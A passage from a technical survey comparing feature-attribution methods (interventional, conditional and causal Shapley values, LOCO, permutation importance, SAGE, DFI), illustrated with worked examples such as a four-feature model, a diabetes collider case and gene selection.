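The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They moved single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions correctly indicated which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients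 and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

These results are compatible with the success of interventional values in the LendingClub test. That model's log odds were linear, and the test replaced features with their averages, which is the comparison interventional values describe. The networks were nonlinear, and the changes were small steps away from the case being explained.

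The theorem proves less than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't cover linear models, where attributions recover the weights, or gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for sufficiently small changes. It also limits only what users can learn from attributions alone. Anyone who can run the model can make the change of interest and look at the output, as the Rotterdam auditors did. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output never changes faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with a detection rate above 90% and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

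## The case for respecting how features vary together

Changing an input and rerunning the model shows how the output responds to that change, but not what an observer can infer about the prediction from a feature's value, because features in real data rarely change one at a time. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, base their attributions on what an observer can infer. For someone who knows only the features in $S$, the guess of the model's output with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional value function, $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. A feature's conditional Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which learning its value changes that guess, over all orders in which someone could learn the features.

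Aas and colleagues warn that treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. This warning holds only for readers who share their purpose, because someone who wants to know the effect of setting an input would call the same explanations right.

In a linear model, the two kinds of Shapley value differ only in how they fill in the unknown features. The interventional rule uses the averages $\mu_{\bar S}$. If the features follow a normal distribution, the conditional rule uses a regression on the known features:

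$$E[X_{\bar S} \mid x_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S)$$

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues use this formula to explain the output of the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The interventional attributions are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations. If $X_2$ and $X_3$ have correlation $\rho$ and $X_1$ is independent of both, the conditional attributions are 1, $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, $X_2$ and $X_3$ carry nearly the same information, and their attributions both approach 2.5.

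### Staying close to real inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how much off-manifold inputs distort interventional values, using artificial data for which the correct explanation was known. Each of 20 features was a noisy reading of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the 10,000 cases, the outliers, the first five features reflected the opposite number from the rest. An outlier detector classified every case correctly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to those five features.

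Interventional values failed this test for a quarter of outliers with minimal noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. The errors arise because the interventional calculation creates its own outliers. When only some of the normal features are known, it takes the others from a randomly chosen case, and about half the time that case has the opposite hidden number. The row then looks abnormal before the five odd features are included.

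This is better evidence than the LendingClub test, because the right answer doesn't come from either Shapley formula. It is also a favourable case for conditional values, because an outlier here is only a break in the usual relationship between features.

Frye and colleagues also showed that a model can be trained so that interventional values don't reveal its dependence on a sensitive feature. They trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its interventional value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. The retrained network could presumably recover much of the same information from features that vary with sex.

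An auditor who relies on interventional values may therefore wrongly clear a model that uses proxies in place of sex. With conditional values, the auditor may instead wrongly flag a model for using a legitimate feature that happens to correlate with sex, as Sundararajan and Najmi warned.

### What retrained models would predict

Conditional values describe the data more than the model when the model is good. If $f(X) = E[Y \mid X]$, averaging over the unknown features gives

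$$E[f(X) \mid X_S] = E[Y \mid X_S]$$

The right side is what an ideal model trained only on the features in $S$ would predict. Conditional Shapley values therefore show how each feature would have helped a family of models, one for each set $S$, although the analyst has only one of them.

Frye and colleagues checked this with a survey of drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes/no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and calculated how much each answer improved accuracy on average. These averages agreed with the first forest's conditional values and differed from its interventional values.

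The agreement also limits what we can learn from conditional values. Like marginal correlations, they are the same for any two models with the same outputs on real data.

### LOCO and conditional permutation importance

A simpler way to account for shared information is to remove one feature at a time. LOCO retrains the model without feature $j$ and measures the rise in error. For ideal models and squared error,

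$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = E\bigl[(Y - E[Y \mid X_{-j}])^2\bigr] - E\bigl[(Y - f(X))^2\bigr] = E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})\bigr]$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the features except $j$. If the others can stand in for $X_j$, the retrained model loses little and the score is small.

Conditional permutation importance keeps the original model. It replaces $X_j$ with a new draw $\tilde X_j$ from its distribution given the other features, then measures the rise in error. Ordinary permutation importance ignores the other features when it redraws the value, so it can produce unrealistic combinations, such as pregnant men.

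For ideal models and squared error, conditional permutation importance is exactly twice LOCO. Once $X_{-j}$ is fixed, the original output and the output with $\tilde X_j$ are two independent draws from the same distribution. The expected squared difference between them is twice the variance of that distribution, and LOCO is the average of that variance. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, use this equality to reject the common view that the two methods are not comparable when only one retrains the model. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, build the factor of one half into their definition and note that the equality can fail for other measures of error.

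An importance measure's null hypothesis is the condition under which its true score is zero. This condition differs between measures, so a score above zero means something different for each. The table assumes an ideal model.

| Measure | The score is zero when |
|---|---|
| Marginal correlation | The feature has no linear relationship with the prediction |
| LOCO or conditional permutation importance, squared error | Adding the feature to all the others does not change the expected target |
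| LOCO, cross-entropy error | The feature is independent of the target given all the others |
| Conditional Shapley share of variance | Adding the feature never changes the expected target, whichever others are known |

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows why the choice of loss function matters. Suppose $X_2$ sets the average of the target and $X_1$ affects only how widely the target varies around it. The ideal prediction under squared error ignores $X_1$, so LOCO for $X_1$ is zero. Under cross-entropy, which scores the whole predicted distribution, LOCO would detect $X_1$.

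Conditional Shapley values have the strictest null hypothesis, and a feature that adds nothing to the full set can easily fail it. Suppose the target depends only on $X_1$, and a second normal feature correlates with $X_1$ at 0.6. The second feature explains 36% of the predictions' variance alone and nothing more once $X_1$ is included, so its share is the average of the two, 18%. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use the same set-up to argue that Shapley values can lead scientists to false discoveries. Their further claim that a feature must be independent of every other feature to score zero is too strong, because two features that correlate only with each other and are unrelated to the target would both score zero.

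### The four-feature example, computed in full

We apply these measures to the four-feature example, assuming that all four underlying quantities are normally distributed. Here $v(S)$ is the variance of the best guess, $\mathrm{Var}(E[f(X) \mid X_S])$, which rises from 0 when no features are known to 1.25 when all are. $X_3$ is independent of the rest and always adds 0.25. The other features explain the following amounts of variance.

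| Known features | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.20 |
| $X_2$ | 0 |
| $X_4$ | 0.80 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 1.00 |
| $X_1, X_4$ | 0.81 |
| $X_2, X_4$ | 0.80 |
| $X_1, X_2, X_4$ | 1.00 |

A feature's Shapley share is the gain in $v$ when that feature becomes known, averaged over all orderings of the features. Grouping these gains by how many other features are already known shows where each share comes from.

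| Feature | None known | One known | Two known | Three known | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_4$ | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.50 |
| $X_1$ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| $X_3$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The "none known" column equals the squared marginal correlation times 1.25, so it ranks the features in the same order as correlation does. The "three known" column is LOCO. In this example, the conditional Shapley share averages these two columns and the ones between them, so it can disagree with both correlation and LOCO.

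The next table sets all the measures side by side.

| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the predictions | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | $X_4, X_3, X_1, X_2$ |
| Standard deviation of interventional attributions | 2.24 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 | $X_1, X_2, X_3, X_4$ |
| Permutation importance | 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | $X_1, X_2, X_3, X_4$ |
| Conditional Shapley share | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $X_4, X_1, X_3, X_2$ |
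| LOCO | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 | $X_3, X_1, X_2, X_4$ |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0 | $X_3, X_1, X_2, X_4$ |

$X_1$ ranks below $X_3$ by correlation but above it by conditional share, because $X_1$ becomes far more informative once the disturbance $X_2$ is known. The proxy $X_4$ ranks first on both measures because it is the best single source of information about the signal, and in most orderings it is added before $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both present and make it redundant.

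$X_4$ falls from first to last under LOCO, because $X_1 - X_2$ recovers the signal exactly. $X_3$ rises to first because the other features can't replace it. $X_1$ and $X_2$ each score only about 0.2, because a model retrained without either one would use $X_4$ instead.

Permutation importance ranks $X_1$ and $X_2$ far above the rest because the original model cannot switch to other features when one of them is shuffled. After shuffling, $X_1$ no longer cancels the disturbance in $X_2$, and the error rises by 10, eight times the variance of the predictions. Redrawing $X_1$ to fit the observed $X_2$ and $X_4$ preserves most of the cancellation, so the error rises by only 0.40.

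The ranking here also depends on how the attributions are summarized. Ranking the features by the standard deviation of their conditional attributions gives the same order as correlation, with 0.57 for $X_4$, 0.50 for $X_3$, 0.36 for $X_1$ and 0.25 for $X_2$. The variance share equals the covariance between a feature's attributions and the predictions. It is larger for $X_1$ than for $X_3$ because the attributions of $X_1$ correlate more strongly with the predictions, at 0.74 against 0.45.

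Conditional shares are never negative, because extra information cannot reduce the variance that a best guess explains. In the sign-reversal example, the conditional shares are 80% and 20%, whereas Pratt's measure gave 133% and −33%. The covariance of interventional attributions with the predictions is Pratt's measure, so it can be negative. Frye and colleagues found a similar problem in real data on abalone, a shellfish, which included seven closely correlated measurements of weight and length. One feature's average interventional value over the data was strongly negative, as if the feature made the model less accurate.

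### Body mass index in a model that omits it

Chen and colleagues used a health survey of 25,535 people to test what attribution an unused feature receives. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index (BMI), then calculated attributions for all five features. The interventional value of BMI was zero for everyone. The conditional method assigned some importance to BMI and reduced the relative importance of the other four features.

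The credit therefore depends on which features the analyst lists as well as on the model. Two analysts could explain the same prediction from the same model and give age different amounts of credit because only one of them included BMI.

Crediting BMI misleads a patient who wants to dispute a risk score, because the model never reads BMI and correcting a wrong entry would change nothing. But credit for an absent feature is useful to a regulator checking whether a model that omits ethnicity still tracks it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can find such proxies too. In the four-feature example, the correlation of 0.80 already flags $X_4$. Neither measure shows whether the model reconstructs the sensitive feature or uses something that matters in its own right, as waist circumference may.

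### Finding 40 genes among 1,000

The same sharing of credit can help a scientist who cares about the process behind the data. Chen and colleagues took gene-activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value.

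Both rankings beat chance, but the conditional ranking included more of the 40 true genes at every cutoff. When several genes rise and fall together, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others. If it drops a true gene, that gene's interventional value is zero, but its conditional value includes some of the credit from the genes correlated with it.

Changing the model worked about as well. Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, whose extra penalty spreads weight across correlated genes. Ranking genes by interventional values then recovered more true genes than it had with the Lasso. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

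A scientist who can choose the model may therefore not need conditional values, but an auditor of somebody else's model can't choose it. The experiment also used a simple additive response and didn't compare Shapley values with plain correlations, which share credit among correlated genes with almost no computation. Its results support sharing credit in this kind of search, but don't show that Shapley values are the best way to do it.

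### Disentangled Feature Importance

LOCO gives two identical features a score of zero each, however much the prediction depends on what they measure. Du and colleagues designed Disentangled Feature Importance (DFI) to credit both.

DFI first transforms the features into the same number of independent variables $Z$. It does this by optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving the data as little as possible. It then calculates LOCO for each $Z_j$, where independence means that no other variable can stand in. Finally, it passes the importance back to the original features according to how strongly each one changes with each $Z_j$:

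$$\mathrm{DFI}_l = \sum_j E\left[\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\eta(Z) \mid Z_{-j}\bigr)\left(\frac{\partial S_l}{\partial z_j}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\eta(z)$ is the expected target and $S_l(z)$ the expected value of feature $l$, both given $Z = z$.

For a linear model with normal features, scaled to variance 1, the calculation needs only the weights $\beta$ and the square root of the correlation matrix, $R^{1/2}$:

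$$\mathrm{DFI}_l = \sum_j \bigl(R^{1/2}\bigr)_{jl}^2\,\bigl(R^{1/2}\beta\bigr)_j^2$$

These scores add up to the variance of the predictions, and Du and colleagues note that they match a method for dividing $R^2$ that Genizi published in 1993. In the four-feature example, the scores are 0.54 for $X_4$, 0.27 for $X_1$, 0.25 for $X_3$ and 0.19 for $X_2$. They are close to the conditional Shapley shares and rank the features in the same order, but calculating them doesn't require going through every subset of features.

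The scores depend on the transformation. Suppose $X_1 = X_2 = U$ and the model is $\beta_1X_1 + \beta_2X_2$. Du and colleagues take $U$ as one independent variable and unrelated noise as the other, which gives each copy the full variance of the predictions. The matrix formula instead gives each feature half of that variance as their correlation approaches 1. Du and colleagues accept this dependence and describe DFI as a family of measures, so a study has to report which version it used.

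Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that DFI inflates the importance of irrelevant features and so leads to many false discoveries. They want a measure to score a feature zero exactly when it is independent of the target given all the other features. Du and colleagues don't dispute that DFI breaks this rule. They say a high score shows that a feature carries some of the predictive signal and shouldn't be read as a reason to keep the feature in a smaller model, so the false discoveries are errors only for a reader who is selecting features.

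### The confusion over the word "marginal"

Some papers call the interventional rule "marginal". A method that uses this rule need not measure marginal association, and the similar names have misled people.

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) shows the problem. It applies the Shapley formula to the reduction in a model's error instead of to its output. Conditional SAGE samples the unknown features given the known ones, while "marginal" SAGE samples them independently. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, for an ideal model, marginal SAGE gives zero to any feature that adds no predictive information beyond the other features, however strongly it is associated with the target. The model ignores such a feature, so resampling its values has no effect. Conditional SAGE does give the feature credit if it is associated with the target.

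In the four-feature example, "marginal" SAGE gives 1.00 to $X_1$, 0.25 to $X_3$ and zero to $X_2$ and $X_4$. The zero for $X_4$, which has the highest marginal correlation, confirms the result. The zero for $X_2$ contradicts another part of the same proposition, that only features that add nothing to the others can score zero. The model depends on $X_2$, but adding it before $X_1$ increases the error by 4 and adding it after $X_1$ reduces the error by 4, so its average contribution is zero. For linear models, "marginal" SAGE is again Pratt's product measure.

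Researchers also disagree about ordinary permutation importance. Ewald and colleagues link it to unconditional association, while Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, for an ideal model, a feature's importance is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to the others. The four-feature example supports the proof, because only $X_4$ has zero permutation importance.

The proof describes what happens as a model approaches the ideal, but a fitted model can be highly accurate without being close enough for the result to hold. Ewald and colleagues simulated a target unrelated to two features that were almost copies of each other. Their linear model explained 99.7% of the target's variance in test data but included the terms $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. These terms nearly cancel in unshuffled data, but shuffling either feature breaks the cancellation, so both features appeared important.

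### Estimating the conditional distributions

These measures require conditional distributions that nobody observes. In their survey of Shapley algorithms, Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. A dataset may contain no one else exactly that tall, so averaging the predictions for matching people would return only that person's own prediction. Accepting anyone within 0.025 feet helps when matching on one feature, but few people will match on all ten if there are ten features. The analyst also has to decide what counts as similar.

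The alternatives replace the missing matches with assumptions or further models. One option from Aas and colleagues is to assume normal distributions, which is fast but biased when the assumption fails. Frye and colleagues train a generative model to produce realistic values for the unknown features. They also propose a surrogate, a second model that is given each row with some features hidden and is trained to reproduce the original model's output. The conditional expectation minimizes squared error, so a surrogate trained well on that loss estimates it directly. In their tests, the surrogate was more accurate than the generative model.

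An analyst can compare two estimates of the conditional expectation by how well they predict the model's output, since the true conditional expectation has the lowest possible error. But that lowest error is unknown for real data, so the comparison doesn't show how far the better estimate is from the truth.

One popular version of Tree SHAP, a fast method for decision trees, uses the paths through the trees to approximate conditional values. Aas and colleagues found that this approximation could be highly inaccurate when features were dependent, and in the LSD experiment its results roughly followed the interventional values instead.

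Interventional values are easier to estimate, because averaging over a random sample of real rows gives an unbiased estimate of their value function. But the model's outputs for rows that combine features from different real rows may be meaningless, so an accurate estimate can still be uninformative.

LOCO and conditional permutation importance take much less computation than conditional Shapley values because they remove one feature at a time. For Rotterdam's 315 features, LOCO needs 315 retrained models, and conditional permutation importance needs 315 models that each predict one feature from the rest. To redraw a feature, the analyst can shuffle its prediction errors, as one of Borgonovo and colleagues' measures does. This works if the size and spread of the errors don't depend on the other features.

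Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that scores from retraining vary more from run to run. Conditional permutation importance also has a property they call double robustness, which means it gives a useless feature a score of zero if either the predictor or the model that redraws the feature is right.

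## The case for adding causal knowledge

Even perfect estimates of these distributions would not show whether a feature affects the target. The two may be associated because the feature affects the target, because the target affects the feature, or because something else affects both. Clark and colleagues point out that a model can use all three kinds of association equally well, so training does not lead it to distinguish them.

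*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model, $f = \beta x_2$, that ignores its other feature, $X_1$. Both features average zero, and $E[X_2 \mid x_1] = \alpha x_1$. The same data could arise because $X_1$ causes $X_2$, $X_2$ causes $X_1$, each affects the other, or a hidden factor affects both. Changing $X_1$ in the world changes the prediction only if $X_1$ affects $X_2$. But the data and the model are identical in all four cases, so any measure computed from them alone must give $X_1$ the same score in each. Interventional Shapley values always give it zero, and conditional ones give it $\alpha\beta x_1/2$. For someone who wants to know the effect of changing $X_1$, either score is wrong in some of the cases.

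### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. When a third variable lies on a path between a feature and the target, the arrows' directions determine how knowing that variable's value affects the association between the feature and the target.

| Role of the middle variable | Diagram | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
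| Confounder | discount ← product need → renewal | Path creates an association | Path closed |
| Mediator | sales calls → interactions → renewal | Path creates an association | Path closed |
| Collider | carbohydrate → glucose ← diabetes | Path closed | Path creates an association |

A marginal correlation holds no other feature fixed, so it includes the effect of every confounder but never opens a path through a collider. Regression weights, LOCO and conditional Shapley values take other features into account, which can remove confounding by those features but can also hide effects that pass through mediators and create associations through colliders. An analyst therefore needs the causal graph to decide which features to adjust for.

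### Discounts and advertising

The simulated subscription business from the first section shows how much distortion a confounder can cause. Dillon and colleagues generated data for 10,000 customers but did not record how much each customer needs the product. Each unit of need adds 1.26 to the log odds of renewal, while a discount adds 0.35 per unit, where one unit is a 100% discount.

The sales force gives customers whose need is +1 an average discount of about 19%, and customers whose need is −1 about 31%. The extra 12 points of discount raise the log odds by only 0.04, while the higher need raises them by 2.52, which is enough to reverse the discount's apparent effect.

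Advertising spend, which has no effect on renewal, depends on monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade. Both are in the data, so an analyst can adjust for them. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which uses the other features to predict advertising spend and renewal separately, then tests whether the unexplained part of one predicts the unexplained part of the other. The method correctly found no evidence of an effect (P = 0.85). For discounts, it estimated a large negative effect because it could not adjust for need. They conclude that only some source of randomness, ideally an experiment, could reveal the true effect.

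Sales calls need the opposite treatment from advertising. They raise renewals partly by increasing customer interactions, so a model that includes both features assigns most of the shared effect to interactions. Attributions from a model with sales calls alone came closer to the true effect.

Dillon and colleagues suggest that adjusting is generally safer when the analyst is unsure, because adjusting wrongly tends to hide real effects, while failing to adjust tends to produce false ones. This advice fails for colliders, because adjusting for a collider creates a spurious association.

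### Why a large breakfast seems to protect against diabetes

Martin and Haufe illustrate collider bias with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test despite the doctor's instructions. Glucose $G$ depends on carbohydrate intake $C$ and on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$):

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Carbohydrate intake has mean 60 and standard deviation 25, the noise $U$ has standard deviation 10, and both are normal. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, regardless of what they eat. Bayes' rule gives the probability of diabetes once both measurements are known:

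$$P(Y = 1 \mid G, C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4\,(G - 0.4C - 109.3)}}$$

An ideal model thus subtracts the breakfast's contribution from the glucose reading, which makes carbohydrate intake a suppressor.

Two patients both have a glucose reading of 130, which alone implies a 17.7% chance of diabetes. One ate little at breakfast ($C = 30$), so the meal can't account for the reading and the probability rises to 97%. The other ate a lot ($C = 100$), which explains the reading and lowers the probability to 0.04%.

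The conditional Shapley value of carbohydrate intake averages its contributions over the two orders of adding the features. When intake is added first, it contributes nothing, because intake is independent of diabetes. When it is added second, it lowers the large eater's probability of diabetes from 17.7% to 0.04%, a contribution of −0.177. The average is about −0.09. Across patients, high intakes mostly receive negative attributions, so a reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

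Marginal correlation correctly gives carbohydrate intake zero here, but using it everywhere would miss causes that matter only in combination.

### Setting the other features instead of observing them

Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), keeps the Shapley weights but changes how the other features enter:

$$\phi_{cc}(X_j) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(E[Y \mid X_j, do(X_S)] - E[Y \mid do(X_S)]\bigr)$$

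The analyst observes the feature under study but imagines setting the features in $S$. Here $do$ means changing something in the world, such as a patient's actual glucose level, rather than changing the model's inputs.

Setting a variable removes the arrows that point into it in the causal graph. If a doctor brought a patient's glucose to 130 by infusion, we could infer nothing from the reading about diabetes or breakfast, so carbohydrate intake contributes zero in both orders. Nothing in the graph causes carbohydrate intake, so setting it gives the same information as observing it, and glucose keeps its full credit.

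| Patient with glucose of 130 | Small breakfast | Large breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of diabetes | 97% | 0.04% |
| Conditional value of carbohydrate | +0.40 | −0.09 |
| Conditional value of glucose | +0.42 | −0.06 |
| cc-Shapley value of carbohydrate | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley value of glucose | +0.42 | −0.06 |

One drawback is that the values no longer add up to the prediction. The small eater's probability is 0.82 above the average, but the cc-Shapley values total only 0.42.

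A collider needs two incoming arrows, and setting its value removes both, so setting other features never opens a closed path. A feature with no open path to the target therefore always scores zero under cc-Shapley. This gives cc-Shapley the statistical association property as long as every open path in the graph produces an association. Pure interactions break that condition, and cc-Shapley handles them well for this reason. If two independent ±1 features jointly cause $Y = X_1X_2$, each receives $x_1x_2/2$. If $X_2$ is instead a disturbance that obscures the target in $X_1 = YX_2$, $X_1$ still receives $x_1x_2/2$ but $X_2$ receives zero, even though the data are the same.

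The graph also changes the ranking in the four-feature example. Suppose $X_2$ is the disturbance itself and feeds into $X_1$. With normal variables, the standard deviations of the cc-Shapley values are 0.89 for $X_4$, 0.63 for $X_1$, 0.50 for $X_3$ and zero for $X_2$. If $X_2$ is only a reading of a hidden disturbance, setting the reading doesn't remove the disturbance from $X_1$. The figure for $X_1$ then falls to 0.45, and the order becomes the same as for marginal correlation. (Martin and Haufe assume that the graph has no hidden common causes. This example does, but we know how its data arose and can still apply the definition.)

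### Tests on random systems, body mass index and proteins

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and a target. They recovered the causal graphs with DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that assumes linear relationships and noise that isn't normally distributed. For each system, they compared a feature's regression coefficient when that feature was used alone with its coefficient after they observed or set one other feature. Where the other feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its original value, while setting it left the coefficient unchanged. This agrees with the theory, but they tested only one single-feature set per system, while a full cc-Shapley value with eight features averages over 128 sets of other features.

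In the next example, a simulation, a high body mass index (BMI) appears protective even though the risk of diabetes rises from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. Both diabetes and BMI raise average blood sugar and current glucose, so the two blood measures are colliders. The formula for average blood sugar gives an expected value of 17.25 both for a person with a BMI of 35 and no diabetes and for a person with a BMI of 15 and diabetes. For a given reading, diabetes is therefore less likely at a high BMI. Conditional Shapley values gave BMI a negative relationship with diabetes overall, while cc-Shapley values gave it a positive one.

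In both health examples, the suppressor's cc-Shapley value equals what that feature alone reveals about the target, so a single-feature measure would also have corrected the error. Unlike such a measure, cc-Shapley still credits the glucose reading for what it reveals once breakfast or BMI is known.

The test on real data used measurements of eight signalling proteins, with the level of one of them, PKA, as the target. Another protein, PKC, has a slight positive association with PKA. Its conditional Shapley values were mixed or even negative, whereas its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. Martin and Haufe computed both sets of values from data simulated by a causal model fitted using a published graph. If the graph is right, the result shows that collider bias can matter in a realistic system, but it doesn't show that the graph is right or establish what PKC does to PKA.

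### Asymmetric, causal and do-Shapley values

Other causal versions of the Shapley value measure different things. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. In their census data, they placed age, sex, race and native country before features such as education and occupation. Sex had a relatively small conditional Shapley value for predicting income but the largest asymmetric one, because it received credit for what it reveals about marital status, occupation and working hours.

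Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and use $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, with $do$ referring to the world. These causal Shapley values distinguish the cases that data and model alone cannot:

| How the features are related | Causal value of $X_1$ | Asymmetric value of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ | $\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | 0 | 0 |
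| Each affects the other | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ |
| A hidden factor affects both | 0 | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ |

A model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., illustrates how interventional, asymmetric and causal Shapley values differ. The model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals for two days in October and December 2012, both with temperatures of about 13°C. Interventional values explained the two predictions almost identically, mainly by temperature, although 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to season, and causal values divided it between season and temperature.

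*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan et al., 2022) applies the same idea to the target itself, with $v(S) = E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga et al., 2025) illustrates these do-Shapley values with a salary that depends on age, education and seniority. Giving someone a degree may raise their seniority but can't change their age. The conditional rule wrongly adjusts age as well as seniority, and the interventional rule adjusts neither.

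The breakfast example separates the methods:

| Method | High carbohydrate intake | High glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | Negative | Positive |
| Causal Shapley | Negative | Positive |
| Asymmetric Shapley, for an ideal model | 0 | Positive |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | Positive |

do-Shapley gives glucose zero because lowering a patient's glucose doesn't cure diabetes in this graph. That is the right answer for choosing a treatment but useless for choosing a diagnostic test. The reverse holds for cc-Shapley, which deliberately keeps any association between the feature under study and the target, even a confounded one. In the subscription data it would credit advertising, which predicts renewal but doesn't affect it, while do-Shapley would give advertising zero. Jung and colleagues use the same business as their example, but assume that the company has measured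 product need.

### Where the graph comes from

All these methods depend on causal knowledge the analyst must supply. *shapr* (2025) describes R and Python software for asymmetric and causal Shapley values. Users must provide at least a partial causal order, and for causal values they must also state which groups of features are confounded.

In *Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19*, Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2022) used causal Shapley values to explain infection rates in American counties, and called the choice of causal order "quite subjective". One of their orders treats the share of older residents as a cause of the share of non-white residents, and another reverses this. When they shuffled one order 20 times, the scores of the three most important features (the non-white share, population density and commuting time) changed little, while the scores of less important features varied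 widely. This makes the top of the ranking more credible, but reordering the features can't reveal an unmeasured confounder.

Some errors in the graph do more harm than others. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tests a related attribution method after corrupting 25%, 50% or 75% of the arrows in its graph. Removing or reversing true arrows made the attributions worse, while adding false ones had little effect. Asymmetric Shapley values are more fragile. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is present. For an output of 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from $X_1$ to $X_2$ changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2.

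### The number of subsets

The other obstacle is the amount of computation. For each of the $d$ features, cc-Shapley as defined requires two fitted models for every set of other features, and there are $2^{d-1}$ such sets. Martin and Haufe did not study faster approximations.

Researchers have made more progress on computing do-Shapley values. If every path from $X_1$ to the target passes through $X_3$, setting $X_1$ has no further effect once $X_3$ is set, so the subsets $\{X_3\}$ and $\{X_1, X_3\}$ have the same value. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, group subsets that must have the same value and evaluate each group once. With $d$ features, the number of groups ranges from about $d$ to $2^d$. Twenty features in a single causal chain need about 20 evaluations instead of more than a million.

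The saving disappears when every feature affects the outcome directly, as when an analyst explains a model that takes every feature as input. Sampling orders is then the practical option. Using 1,000 sampled orders, Parafita and colleagues explained one case with 100 features in 21 minutes, compared with 26 minutes without their method for skipping redundant subsets.

### Explaining the disease instead of the model

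cc-Shapley does not use the trained model that an auditor wants to examine. Its formula contains the target and the features, so two hospitals with different diabetes models would get the same values from the same patients. Martin and Haufe consider this an advantage, because their aim is to explain the process behind the data.

For the same reason, they call the negative causal Shapley value of carbohydrate intake false. It is false as a statement about diabetes, but it correctly describes the ideal model, whose predicted probability falls when the carbohydrate entry rises and the glucose entry stays the same. For a patient with a glucose reading of 130, recording a breakfast carbohydrate intake of 100 as 30 would raise the predicted probability of diabetes from 0.04% to 97%. An auditor who saw only the cc-Shapley value of zero might decide that such errors are harmless.

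## Whether attribution rankings survive retraining and recover a known order

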